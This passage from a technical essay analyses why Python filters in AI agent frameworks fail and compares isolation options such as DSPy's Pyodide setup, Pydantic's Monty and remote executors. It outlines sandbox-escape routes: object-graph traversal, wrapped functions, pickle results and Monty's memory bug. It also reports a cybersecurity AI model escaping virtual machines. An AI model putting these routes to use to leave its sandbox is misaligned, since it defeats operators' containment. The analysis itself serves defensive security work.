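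The timing supports calling the smolagents flaws vulnerabilities. The reference page still described the executor as suitable for untrusted code in version 1.25.0. CVE-2025-5120 contradicted that description, and the developers treated it as a defect and fixed it. The maintainers' argument is stronger for versions that carry the new warning, but an escape is just as harmful to a user who missed the warning.

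### Demonstrations, exposure and attacks

Almost all the evidence described here comes from demonstrations. AgentFuzz's developers attacked copies of the agents on their own servers, and Microsoft opened a calculator on a test machine. The LLMSmith researchers ran commands on applications that other people had put online. They reported the flaws to the developers, and used a local copy of an application to show how an attacker could steal users' data or change the answers users saw. The records for the two 2026 smolagents flaws mention a public exploit. In a vulnerability record, this means that someone has published a working method, which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has used it against a victim.

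Wang, Zhao and colleagues examined 63,243 AI services on the public internet and found that 45.6% had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. This shows that many operators are slow to update, but not that anyone has broken in. Three projects, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerable services, and none of them is among the frameworks whose filters failed. The researchers identified services by features of their web pages. A library such as smolagents has no web page, so this method would miss most applications built with it.

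Attackers have exploited at least one closely related flaw, CVE-2025-3248 in the agent-building tool Langflow, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025. Langflow had an endpoint for checking Python code, and attackers could use it to run their own code on the server without logging in. The LLMSmith survey had listed a flaw at the same endpoint two years earlier. The attackers did not need a language model to write the code, so this was not an escape from a restricted interpreter through prompt injection.

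The studies document no attack of that second kind, but they counted flaws and did not look for victims. Such an attack could also be hard to recognise, because these agents normally run new code. An investigator would need both the agent's prompts and the server's logs to see that the code had started with a stranger's text.

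## Why the filters fail in the same way as rexec

The table compares ten restricted interpreters and filters. Each row gives one route the filter missed, what the fix added, and whether another bypass followed.

| Filter | What it checked | What it missed | What the fix added | Another bypass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rexec` | Built-ins, imports and some attributes | Changes to new-style classes | No fix; van Rossum disabled the module | Yes, through descriptors |
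| pysandbox | Built-ins and attributes | Changes to the `__builtins__` dictionary | A ban on some dictionary operations | Yes, through another dictionary method |
| RestrictedPython | Syntax before the run, attributes during it | Stack frames, through generators | A blocklist of attribute names | Yes, through string formatting |
| NumExpr | Characters in a formula | Unicode letters that Python converts to ordinary ones | An allowlist of two attributes | None known |
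| PALChain | Import statements and four function names | The `__import__` function | A fifth function name | Yes, through dunder attributes |
| LlamaIndex's `safe_eval` | Underscores and forbidden actions | Harmful code without underscores | Unclear from the advisories | Yes, through a permitted pandas function |
| smolagents | Imports, functions and attributes, during the run | Permitted functions that call other functions | A check attached to each function | Yes, through dunder methods |
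| PraisonAI | Names in the syntax tree, and `getattr` calls | The `__self__` attribute of permitted functions | `__self__` on the blocklist | Yes, through string formatting |
| Semantic Kernel | A single lambda without listed names | The object graph, starting from a tuple | Allowlists of syntax and functions, and a blocklist of attributes | None known |
| CrewAI's SandboxPython | Built-ins and a blocklist of modules | The `ctypes` module | No fix; CrewAI removed the tool | Not applicable |

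Another bypass followed in seven of the ten cases. This doesn't show how often such filters fail in general, because the table includes only filters with a published flaw. The two with no known further bypass, NumExpr and Semantic Kernel, both accept a single expression instead of a whole program. The maintainers of both also replaced part of a blocklist with an allowlist.

### The argument against filtering inside the host program

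Python's core developers made most of the argument against these filters between 2002 and 2016, a piece at a time. It has five premises:

1. The restricted code and the host program share one interpreter.
2. Any object that the code receives can lead to other objects.
3. A check on the source text cannot settle what a program will do when it runs.
4. New versions of Python and its libraries keep adding routes.
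5. One missed route can be enough to take over the host program.

If all five hold, a filter's maintainers have to find every dangerous route through a large and changing system, while an attacker has to find only one. The maintainers therefore have no practical way to show that their filter has no holes, even if it has none at a given time.

### One interpreter for both

In April 2016, Jon Ribbens posted a small restricted interpreter to the python-dev mailing list and invited people to break it. Stinner, who had already given up on pysandbox, warned him that the restricted code could see only a tiny part of Python, but that the code behind that part was huge. Ribbens allowed full use of `str`, Python's text type, and Stinner counted about 20,000 lines of C behind that type alone. CPython's developers also keep a collection of short programs that crash the interpreter, some of which crash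 even the latest version. In *Challenge: Please break this!* (2016), Ribbens accepted that sandboxing Python requires a CPython without bugs that let code take control of it.

Few of the cases depended on such a bug. RestrictedPython's exception-group flaw did, but the code that got past PALChain, smolagents and Semantic Kernel used features of Python that worked as documented. Sharing an interpreter mattered in those three cases because the host program's modules and access keys were in the same process, where any code that got past the filter could reach them.

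PraisonAI's default mode ran the code in a separate process, but with much the same permissions as its parent. A separate interpreter therefore doesn't help much unless someone also limits what its process can do.

### Objects that lead to other objects

In 2003 Ewing suggested to van Rossum that most uses of introspection, in which a program examines its own objects, are harmless. He asked whether Python's developers could separate the few dangerous uses from the rest. "Maybe, maybe not," van Rossum answered. Reading an attribute is the same operation whether the attribute holds a number or a trusted function's global names, so the danger depends on what the attribute holds.

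Ewing also proposed special treatment for the `sys` module. Van Rossum replied that `rexec` already did more or less this by giving restricted code a fake `sys` with only the safe parts. The real `sys` holds a table of every module the program has loaded, from which code could take the unrestricted built-ins or an unsafe extension module (one written in a language such as C). More than twenty years later, Miggo's example escape from smolagents reached the real `sys` through the permitted `warnings` module.

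Attackers also used the object graph to escape PALChain, PraisonAI and Semantic Kernel, so the cases support this premise best. The premise holds only if the code can read attributes. An attacker cannot traverse the graph from a calculator that accepts only numbers and four operators, even though Python stores each number as an object with a class.

Sometimes the host program deliberately gives the code a dangerous function, so the code doesn't have to find a route to one. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) describes such a case in LlamaIndex, whose `safe_eval` wrapper searched the model's code for forbidden actions and passed the rest to `eval`. One permitted pandas function loads saved Python objects from a file, and a file in that format can contain code that runs during loading. An attacker who could get the agent to load a prepared file could therefore run code on the host,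 even though the line the model wrote was an ordinary request to open some data.

### What a check on the source can settle

Palo Alto Networks blamed PALChain's first bypass on the difficulty of restricting a language as dynamic as Python. Another limit applies to every ordinary programming language.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever call `open`. If one could, it could also determine whether any calculation finishes, because someone could give it a program that runs the calculation without using `open` and then calls `open` if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every calculation.

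An imperfect filter can still be useful, because it can refuse any program that it can't show to be safe. The calculator in the earlier example works this way, and Semantic Kernel's developers moved toward this approach when they limited a search filter to comparisons, arithmetic and a few functions. But such a filter also refuses many harmless programs. In Python, it would have to refuse most attribute access and any call to a function it can't identify, which would rule out most of the pandas code that LlamaIndex's users wanted.

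The developers of these filters mostly chose to search for signs of danger instead. `safe_eval` looked for underscores, which every dunder attribute contains, so this check covered far more than PALChain's short list of names. But according to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-3271* (2024), an attacker could still run operating-system commands with code that contained no underscores. The advisory gives the flaw a score of 9.8 and appeared six days after the advisory for another bypass of the same function.

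### A language that keeps changing

Van Rossum declined to repair `rexec` because he expected changes to Python to keep opening holes, as new-style classes had just done. The same thing later happened to RestrictedPython, where the error attribute added in Python 3.10 and the exception groups added in 3.11 both opened holes.

The agent frameworks are much weaker evidence for this premise. Code got past PALChain, Semantic Kernel and CrewAI's SandboxPython using features that had been in Python for at least fifteen years. `ctypes`, for instance, was added to the standard library in 2006. The developers had overlooked old, well-documented parts of the language rather than failed to keep up with new ones.

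Changes in libraries may matter more for agents than changes in Python. Smolagents relies on a blocklist inside authorised packages, so an update to one of those packages can add a module that nobody on the smolagents team has reviewed.

Filters change too, and repairs can be incomplete. GCVE (2026) lists the most recent smolagents flaw in the local executor under a title that includes the words "Incomplete Fix". Debian's developers faced a similar uncertainty about `rexec` in January 2003. Martin Schulze wanted to know what the vulnerabilities were before anyone "blindly" crippled the software. The reply, in *Python rexec and Bastion flaws* (2003), linked to two known bugs and added that nobody knew how many others there were.

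### How much one omission costs

Well before he abandoned pysandbox, Stinner wrote in *Add a frozendict builtin type* (2012) that its design relied mostly on a blocklist, "so any omission would lead to a vulnerability". He thought at the time that pysandbox worked fairly well for short test scripts but wasn't ready for real programs.

Even very careful developers can be more likely than not to leave a hole in a filter. Suppose a filter has to block 100 separate routes, and its developers have a 99% chance of noticing each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that they notice all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. These numbers are invented, real routes aren't independent, and nobody knows how many there are.

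A filter failure has severe consequences because the code that enforces the rules has the host program's full permissions. Cappos, Dadgar and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of sandboxes in *Retaining Sandbox Containment Despite Bugs in Privileged Memory-Safe Code*. A sandbox's standard library often has to perform low-level operations that are forbidden to untrusted code, and existing designs put all the security checks in one large body of trusted code. A bug anywhere in that code can defeat the whole sandbox, so the researchers looked for a design that would contain such bugs.

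CERT/CC warns that an attacker who exploits CrewAI's missing `ctypes` entry may then be able to trigger the other flaws in the same report. PraisonAI's three layers of protection didn't prevent this kind of failure, because all of them worked inside Python and more than one missed the same names when they were assembled from pieces.

Not every omission gives an attacker the whole host, however. The `compile` flaw in pysandbox let code read files but not change them, and string formatting in PraisonAI returned only text. For the incomplete fix in smolagents, GCVE's record contains both NVD's score of 10 and CISA's judgement that the technical impact is "partial". The premise therefore holds only in the cautious form that one omission can expose the whole host. How much the attacker gets depends on what the host process can reach.

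### Checks that run with the program

Run-time guards are the best technical answer to the problem with checking source text. RestrictedPython calls a guard whenever the code reads an attribute, and smolagents applies its rules as it evaluates each operation. Both can check the complete name, even if the program assembled it from fragments, and examine the object itself.

A guard can act only on operations that go through it. Ribbens's interpreter replaced `getattr` with a guarded version and also checked the syntax tree. Stinner escaped through `update_wrapper`, a standard library function that copies attributes from one function to another. `update_wrapper` used the real `getattr`, so its attribute lookups bypassed the guard. Stinner added that code with access to an object's `__dict__` could probably get any of that object's attributes, again without calling the guarded function.

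RestrictedPython had the same problem with string formatting, and smolagents had it with `map`. Its wrapped functions now close the route through `map`, but they don't restrict functions that no one has wrapped.

Guards can also fail when they work as intended, as RestrictedPython's did when they allowed access to generator frames. So run-time guards remove the uncertainty about which operations the code is performing, but someone still has to decide which operations are dangerous.

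### An interpreter without the host's objects

Another objection is that the object graph is dangerous only if it contains something an attacker could use. If an interpreter kept its own objects in its own memory and received only text and numbers from the host program, code could follow every reference it found without reaching the host's modules.

PyPy's sandbox ran full Python in a separate process. PyPy's documentation calls this approach "very different" from restricting what kind of Python an attacker may run, and refers readers to pysandbox for the reason.

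The objection doesn't hold for the filters in the table, though, because each ran either among the host program's objects or, in PraisonAI's default mode, in a process with permissions similar to the host's. This includes the smolagents executor, which keeps its own table of variables but stores ordinary Python objects in it.

An interpreter without host objects can run in the host's process if it keeps its memory separate, though a bug in the interpreter is still a danger. The host must also control which of the agent's tools the code may call. If one of those tools can read any file, the code can too, without following any object references.

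### Accidents and the cost of an attack

A filter that fails against attackers can still be worth having because it stops accidents. A model that mistakenly writes a command to delete a folder will normally do it by importing the usual module, and a simple filter will stop it. Hugging Face's post about the checks it added in 2025 lists fewer accidental vulnerabilities among the benefits.

A model can also learn from a filter's error messages what it may do instead. A participant in *Challenge: escape from the pysandbox* (2010) assumed that Google, which let people run Python on its machines, used its Python sandbox mostly to inform users about what they could and couldn't do, and relied on the operating system for the real security. Daniel Fetchinson agreed, and wondered whether anyone then needed a watertight sandbox in Python.

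Filters also make attacks harder, which will put off some attackers. Instead of asking for a command in plain English, a visitor needs to know about Python's internals and has to get the model to write unusual code without changing or refusing it.

The first attacker makes most of that effort, because others can copy a working method once it is published. GCVE's record for the incomplete smolagents fix links to one. The record also includes an estimate from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which in October 2026 gave about a 0.7% chance that attackers would use the flaw within 30 days. That is somewhat reassuring for operators, but the estimate covers the flaw in general and is a poor guide to the risk for an agent that someone has a particular reason to attack.

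A filter can do harm if people trust it too much and leave out a stronger barrier. In 2002, van Rossum gave this as a reason for removing restricted execution. He asked who would be responsible if someone broke into a site that relied on it. Even if nobody lost any data, he wrote, a hole would be more embarrassing "the more we advertise this as secure." So whether a filter is worth keeping depends partly on what its makers tell people about it.

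### Differences from rexec

The agent filters fail in the same way as `rexec`, but their protections are weaker. `rexec` relied on the interpreter's restricted mode, described in Python's manual, which blocked access to certain attributes whether the code used a dot or `getattr`. In smolagents, code could read such attributes through `map`. Restricted mode should have blocked this too, because a built-in function written in C doesn't change which Python code is running.

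PALChain and the other agent filters run on an unmodified Python, which gives restricted code any attribute it manages to request. The advantage is that their maintainers can release a fix without waiting for a new version of Python. The filters also don't need every Python developer to think about security when changing the interpreter, as Hylton complained that restricted mode did.

The responses also differed. Van Rossum added a line to `rexec` that stopped any program from using it, but most of the agent filters are still there, with new warnings. LangChain's developers added a notice to PALChain and later an opt-in setting, and Hugging Face now tells developers not to treat its local executor as a security boundary. LlamaIndex already had a warning. When HiddenLayer reported the pandas problem on 6 June 2024, LlamaIndex's maintainers replied the same day that their security policy exempts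 the experimental package from CVEs because the risk is known and documented. HiddenLayer published its findings on 30 August.

There are exceptions among both the agent frameworks and the projects that used `rexec`. CrewAI removed its filter, and PostgreSQL's developers responded to the end of `rexec` by relabelling PL/Python as untrusted. The database enforced that label. PALChain's opt-in setting also provides some enforcement, unlike a sentence in the documentation.

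The difference probably depends more on the alternatives the maintainers could offer than on how seriously they took the flaws. Van Rossum had no working replacement and nobody to repair the old module. Hugging Face can send its users to a remote executor and keep the local one for people who run their own experiments. That arrangement is reasonable for a researcher with a fixed set of questions, but poor for a public website whose developer has kept the default settings.

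Finally, an agent's code comes from a different kind of author than the code `rexec` was built for. According to Wheeler's *Python* chapter, `rexec` was meant mainly for applets and other code that arrives over a network, although programmers could also use it to limit their own code. An applet's author was usually a stranger and chose every character of it. An agent's code comes from a model that the operator selected, and most of it is harmless. Hugging Face presented this as reassuring in its early documentation for smolagents.

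Choosing the model protects against one that someone has trained to do harm, but much less against prompt injection, which the attack in JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) depends on. The attacker has to get the model to write the hostile code, and the model may refuse or get it wrong. Someone who writes a hostile applet never faced that obstacle. But an agent that reads web pages can't refuse text from strangers, whereas a browser can refuse to run applets from unknown sites and still display their pages.

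## What frameworks run model-written code in instead

Maintainers who no longer claim their filters are secure mostly tell developers to run model-written code in isolation. The code can run in a rented virtual machine, a container or a small interpreter on the same computer, and each gives it access to different things.

### Remote executors in smolagents

Hugging Face directs smolagents users to remote executors for untrusted code. It offers executors for Docker, E2B, Modal and Blaxel, all of which run ordinary Python with whatever packages the developer installs.

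By default, the Docker executor in smolagents starts a container on the developer's own machine. The container runs a Jupyter kernel, the long-running Python session behind a data-science notebook, and smolagents sends it code through a local port. A container usually has network access, so hostile code can send out any data the agent has given it unless someone restricts that access.

The other three are commercial services. E2B gives each session a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own copy of Linux, and lets customers control network traffic in both directions. It also has a vault for keys that an agent can use "but never read". An attacker who controls the code can't steal a key from the vault, but can still use it for anything it permits.

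smolagents also had a WebAssembly executor, which JFrog recommended in September 2025 as a replacement for the local one. Hugging Face had added it that July, in version 1.20.0. The announcement, *New in smolagents v1.20.0*, called it an initial implementation "with known limitations" and invited outside developers to extend it. The package description in Roucher (2026), in *smolagents 1.25.0*, still mentioned it on 14 May 2026. The reference page for version 1.26.0, which the package site piwheels dates to 29 May, has no entry for it, so Hugging Face seems to have dropped it. It was the only isolated option in smolagents that needed neither Docker nor an account with an outside company.

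### DSPy and Python in WebAssembly

DSPy, a framework for building programs out of calls to language models, still uses Pyodide and Deno. Pyodide is the whole of CPython compiled to WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that browsers can run. Willison explains in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* that Python is harder to put into this format than Rust, because features such as `eval` need a full interpreter at run time. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can call only the outside functions it is given. Pyodide runs inside Deno, a JavaScript runtime that restricts access to files and the network.

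According to DSPy, code in its interpreter has no access to the host's files, network or environment variables by default. A run goes as follows:

1. DSPy starts Deno as a separate process. Deno may read the script that runs Pyodide, its own cache and any files the developer has listed. It gets no network access and can write no files unless the developer lists them too.
2. Once Pyodide has loaded, the script gives up its access to the cache.
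3. DSPy sends the model's code to the process as a JSON message.
4. If the code calls one of the agent's tools, the process sends a message back with the tool's name and arguments. DSPy runs the tool in the host program and returns the answer.
5. The result of the code comes back as another JSON message.

If a developer makes a file writable, DSPy by default copies any changes the code makes to it back to the original after the run. DSPy refuses write access to its runtime files, because the code could use that access to rewrite its own sandbox.

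Deno's permissions matter because Pyodide lets Python code call the JavaScript around it. The company Pydantic built a similar tool, mcp-run-python. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) reports that Python code in that tool could modify the surrounding JavaScript environment. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25904* (2026) adds that the tool gave Deno too many permissions, so the code could also send requests to services on the host machine. Pydantic has archived the project, and INCIBE considers a fix unlikely.

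In DSPy's default set-up, Python code that reached the JavaScript layer would still run in a process without network access. Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* now rates Pyodide's security as "poor" for server use and notes that memory limits are hard to enforce in Deno.

### Monty, an interpreter without CPython's objects

In early 2026, Pydantic released its next attempt, Monty, an interpreter for a subset of Python. Monty is written in Rust and contains no part of CPython. According to Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, the interpreter translates Python into its own instructions and executes them itself, without calling any C code.

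In Monty, an empty tuple is an entry in Monty's own memory, and any reference that code follows from it leads to something else Monty has created. Monty has no class for starting other programs, so the object graph doesn't contain one, and nobody has to compile a list of dangerous attributes.

Pydantic's Monty interpreter has no instructions for reading a file. When code calls `open`, Monty pauses and passes a description of the request to the host program, which decides whether to carry it out. Pydantic's *Security Model* says that access to files, the network and other programs is absent rather than blocked: "the capability does not exist" in the interpreter. Monty can allow `eval` and `exec`, two of the first functions PALChain banned, because a string run as code can do only what the code that called it could already do.

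Pydantic's *Monty* gives the example of a model that has to work out how long a chocolate bar could power a light bulb:

```python
kcal = nutrition('chocolate bar')['kcal']
hours = kcal * 4184 / (bulb_watts * 3600)
```

The host program supplies the number 10 for `bulb_watts` and permits one outside function, `nutrition`. When Monty reaches the call, it pauses and sends the function's name and argument to the host. The host runs the real function and returns a dictionary in which `kcal` is 230. Monty then does the arithmetic, which gives 26.7 hours. Because the real function never enters Monty, the code can't read the function's global names the way Pedroni's code read those of a trusted function in 2003.

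Monty also lets a developer give the code limited access to an object in the host program. In Pydantic's example, the code can read an account's owner and balance and withdraw money, but can't close the account. Monty permits only what the developer lists, whereas `Bastion`, which did a similar job for `rexec`, rejected certain names. If a permitted method returns another object, Monty raises an error unless the developer has chosen rules for that object too. This addresses the problem of an applet getting from a window to the whole browser.

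However, Monty supports much less of Python. At launch it didn't support classes, and Pydantic wrote that it would "probably never" support third-party packages. It now has classes, though they can't inherit from built-in types such as lists. It still can't run pandas, so it couldn't replace the interpreter behind LlamaIndex's table queries. For code that needs libraries such as numpy, Pydantic is building an interface to full sandboxes, starting with Modal's.

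### How someone broke Monty

In April 2026 Pydantic put Monty on a public server and offered $5,000 to anyone who could read a secret from it. Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs did so in less than 48 hours. *Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026) traces the escape to a combination of two bugs.

Rust normally prevents a program from using memory it has already released. Monty's developers had switched this protection off in a few places with Rust's `unsafe` feature, because Python objects refer to one another in ways that Rust's rules make awkward. They wrote down the conditions that kept these places safe, but Monty's garbage collector, which releases objects a program no longer needs, could break those conditions. If code sorted a list using a suitable custom function, the collector could release the list during the sort, and the attacker could put other data in its place. Kwan used this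 to run code on the server and read the secret.

Version 0.0.16 fixed the flaw. Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE received $300 for finding a separate weakness in the test server's virtual file system. That weakness was not enough to reveal the secret.

This was a different kind of mistake from PALChain's. Kwan needed a memory bug, because no chain of ordinary Python features led out of Monty. Developers can search for such bugs systematically, and Hewitt reports that they have re-examined the few `unsafe` blocks. But half of the problem was in the garbage collector, outside those blocks, so a reviewer has to read more than the code marked as dangerous. Hewitt acknowledges that the collector's design could still allow the same kind of error.

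Hewitt also calls it a testament to Monty's design that this was the only issue found after more than a million attacks. The server received almost 1.5 million requests, but they came from about 650 addresses, and many were presumably repeats or slight variations. *Hack Monty 2* (Colvin, 2026) announced a second round in May with a $10,000 prize. Colvin was more careful than Hewitt, writing that even this many requests don't cover every possible attack. By August, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty*, a third round was under way, again with no second sandbox behind Monty.

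The consequences of an escape depend on where Monty runs. Prefect, a company that helped pay for the second prize, uses Monty inside its own software and warned that "a sandbox escape is a host compromise" in that setup. Monty's Python and JavaScript packages now run code in separate worker processes. Each worker starts without the host's environment variables, where programs often keep their access keys. But a worker on the application's machine still has the application's permissions, so escaped code could open the application's files. By default, a worker serves up to 1,000 sessions before Monty replaces it, so an attacker who took over a worker might see its later sessions. Pydantic recommends one session per worker if the users don't trust one another.

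A developer can put a second barrier around Monty. Willison got it working inside WebAssembly in February 2026 (*Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*), and Pydantic sells a server that runs it in containers.

### Results that come back

However well the code is isolated, the host program still needs its result. An early version of Hugging Face's smolagents guide said that running code in E2B made it "impossible for the code to affect your local environment". That was wrong, because the code could still affect it through the way results were returned.

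The remote executors exchanged values with the host in pickle, the format for saved Python objects that HiddenLayer had used against LlamaIndex. Code in the sandbox could return a malicious pickle, and the host would run the attacker's instructions when it loaded the result, even if the container or virtual machine worked as intended.

Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) disclosed the flaw on 18 December 2025, before there was a fix. The Initiative's researchers had reported it nine days earlier through a bug bounty programme, which rejected the report as out of scope. The case was then closed as a duplicate, which suggests someone else had also found the flaw. The advisory's only suggested protection was to restrict interaction with smolagents. Developers who had followed the advice to use a remote executor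 had to wait nearly five months for the fix in version 1.25.0.

That version sends values as JSON, which can hold only plain data such as text, numbers and lists. According to Aikido (2026), smolagents now labels each value with its format, rejects unlabelled values and refuses pickles by default. If the code returns an object that smolagents can't convert safely, the developer gets an error. Setting `allow_pickle` to true restores the old behaviour, but according to the reference page, developers should do this only if they fully trust the environment that runs the code. They can rarely have that trust when the agent reads text from strangers.

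The databases' entries for this flaw differ too. GitLab's *CVE-2025-14931* (2025) lists versions up to 1.23.0 as affected, while Aikido lists only 1.24.0. GitLab's entry gives the flaw a severity score of 10 and still listed no solution in June 2026. It is safest to assume that any version before 1.25.0 has the flaw.

Monty can save its whole state to a file and resume from it later, but a tampered file could make it behave unpredictably or send requests to the host. Pydantic tells developers to load only files produced by a trusted copy of Monty, and to check a cryptographic signature if a file came through an untrusted channel.

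### Tools and outer walls

In both DSPy and Monty, the agent's tools run in the host program with all of its permissions. Pydantic writes that Monty can guarantee that code reaches only what the developer handed it, but not "that what you handed it is safe". A tool that looks up a product's price in a fixed table gives an attacker very little, while one that fetches any web address gives the code the host's network access, including to internal systems. The tool's author has to check the arguments, because they come from the model's code.

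The early smolagents guide took the other approach with E2B. It told developers to list every package their tools needed so that the executor could install them in the sandbox. A tool that runs in the sandbox can't open the host's files, but any password or key it needs has to be available there too.

Code can also escape from these sandboxes. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) of the security company Trail of Bits reports that an AI model specialised in cybersecurity escaped three times from the kind of virtual machine he would normally use as a sandbox. Code that escapes from a container on the application's machine reaches that machine, including its files and keys. Code that escapes from a commercial service reaches one of the provider's computers instead. This protects the application better, but the customer has to send the code and its data to another company.

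### What isolation costs

Pydantic has published the fullest comparison of speed. It measured how long each option took to create a new sandbox and run a first sum, and then to run ten short commands. It made most of the measurements on one laptop in London in September 2026. Daytona is a commercial service like E2B, and wasmtime is an engine that runs WebAssembly inside another program.

| Option | New sandbox | Ten commands | Libraries | What an escape reaches |
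|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain `exec` | 0.1 ms | 0.3 ms | Any | The host program, with nothing to escape |
| Monty | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms | No third-party ones | A worker process on the host machine |
| CPython in wasmtime | 16 ms | 180 ms | Those in pure Python; others need a special build | The host machine |
| Docker | 195 ms | 700 ms | Any | The machine that runs Docker |
| Daytona | 1,500 ms | 400 ms | Any | The provider's machines |
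| Pyodide in Deno | 2,700 ms | 35 ms | Almost all | The host machine |

Pydantic makes Monty, and some of its measurement choices favour Monty. The 0.8 ms figure for Monty excludes the roughly 5 ms needed to start its worker processes, while the other options were timed from a cold start. Pydantic could not reproduce Daytona's advertised creation time of under 90 ms. Blaxel, which Pydantic didn't measure, says its virtual machines wake from hibernation in under 25 ms.

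The column for ten commands is the least useful. An agent often needs variables from its earlier code. Monty keeps them, but Pydantic's set-ups for Docker, Daytona, wasmtime and Pyodide did not, so each new command had to repeat all the previous ones, which meant running 55 commands instead of ten. The Docker executor in smolagents avoids this with its Jupyter kernel, and DSPy keeps the Python session open between runs. Developers who use either would wait for start-up once per session and much less after that.

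Even the start-up time is often short compared with the time the model takes. In another of Pydantic's tests, an agent compared the weather in London and Paris. It took 12.2 seconds with ordinary tool calls and 9.1 seconds when the model wrote code for Monty. Starting a Docker container would have added about 2% to the 9.1 seconds. Starting Pyodide would have taken most of the three seconds saved, but only on the first run of a session.

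Developers therefore probably keep using local executors more for ease of installation than for speed. Docker has to be running on every machine that hosts the agent, and a small Python image takes up about 50 MB. CrewAI's developers wrote their fallback filter for when Docker was unavailable. A commercial service needs an account, a key and a network connection, charges for use, and may break a company's rules on sending data outside. DSPy's developers have made Deno installable with an ordinary Python package, which adds 40 to 50 MiB. The local executor in smolagents comes with the library and needs no separate installation, account or network connection.

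Monty is nearly as convenient, with a download of about 4.5 MB and no other software to set up. Hugging Face already uses it to run model-generated code in its MCP server, which offers tools to outside agents. But the smolagents reference page doesn't list a Monty executor, and many smolagents users would lose pandas and numpy if they switched.
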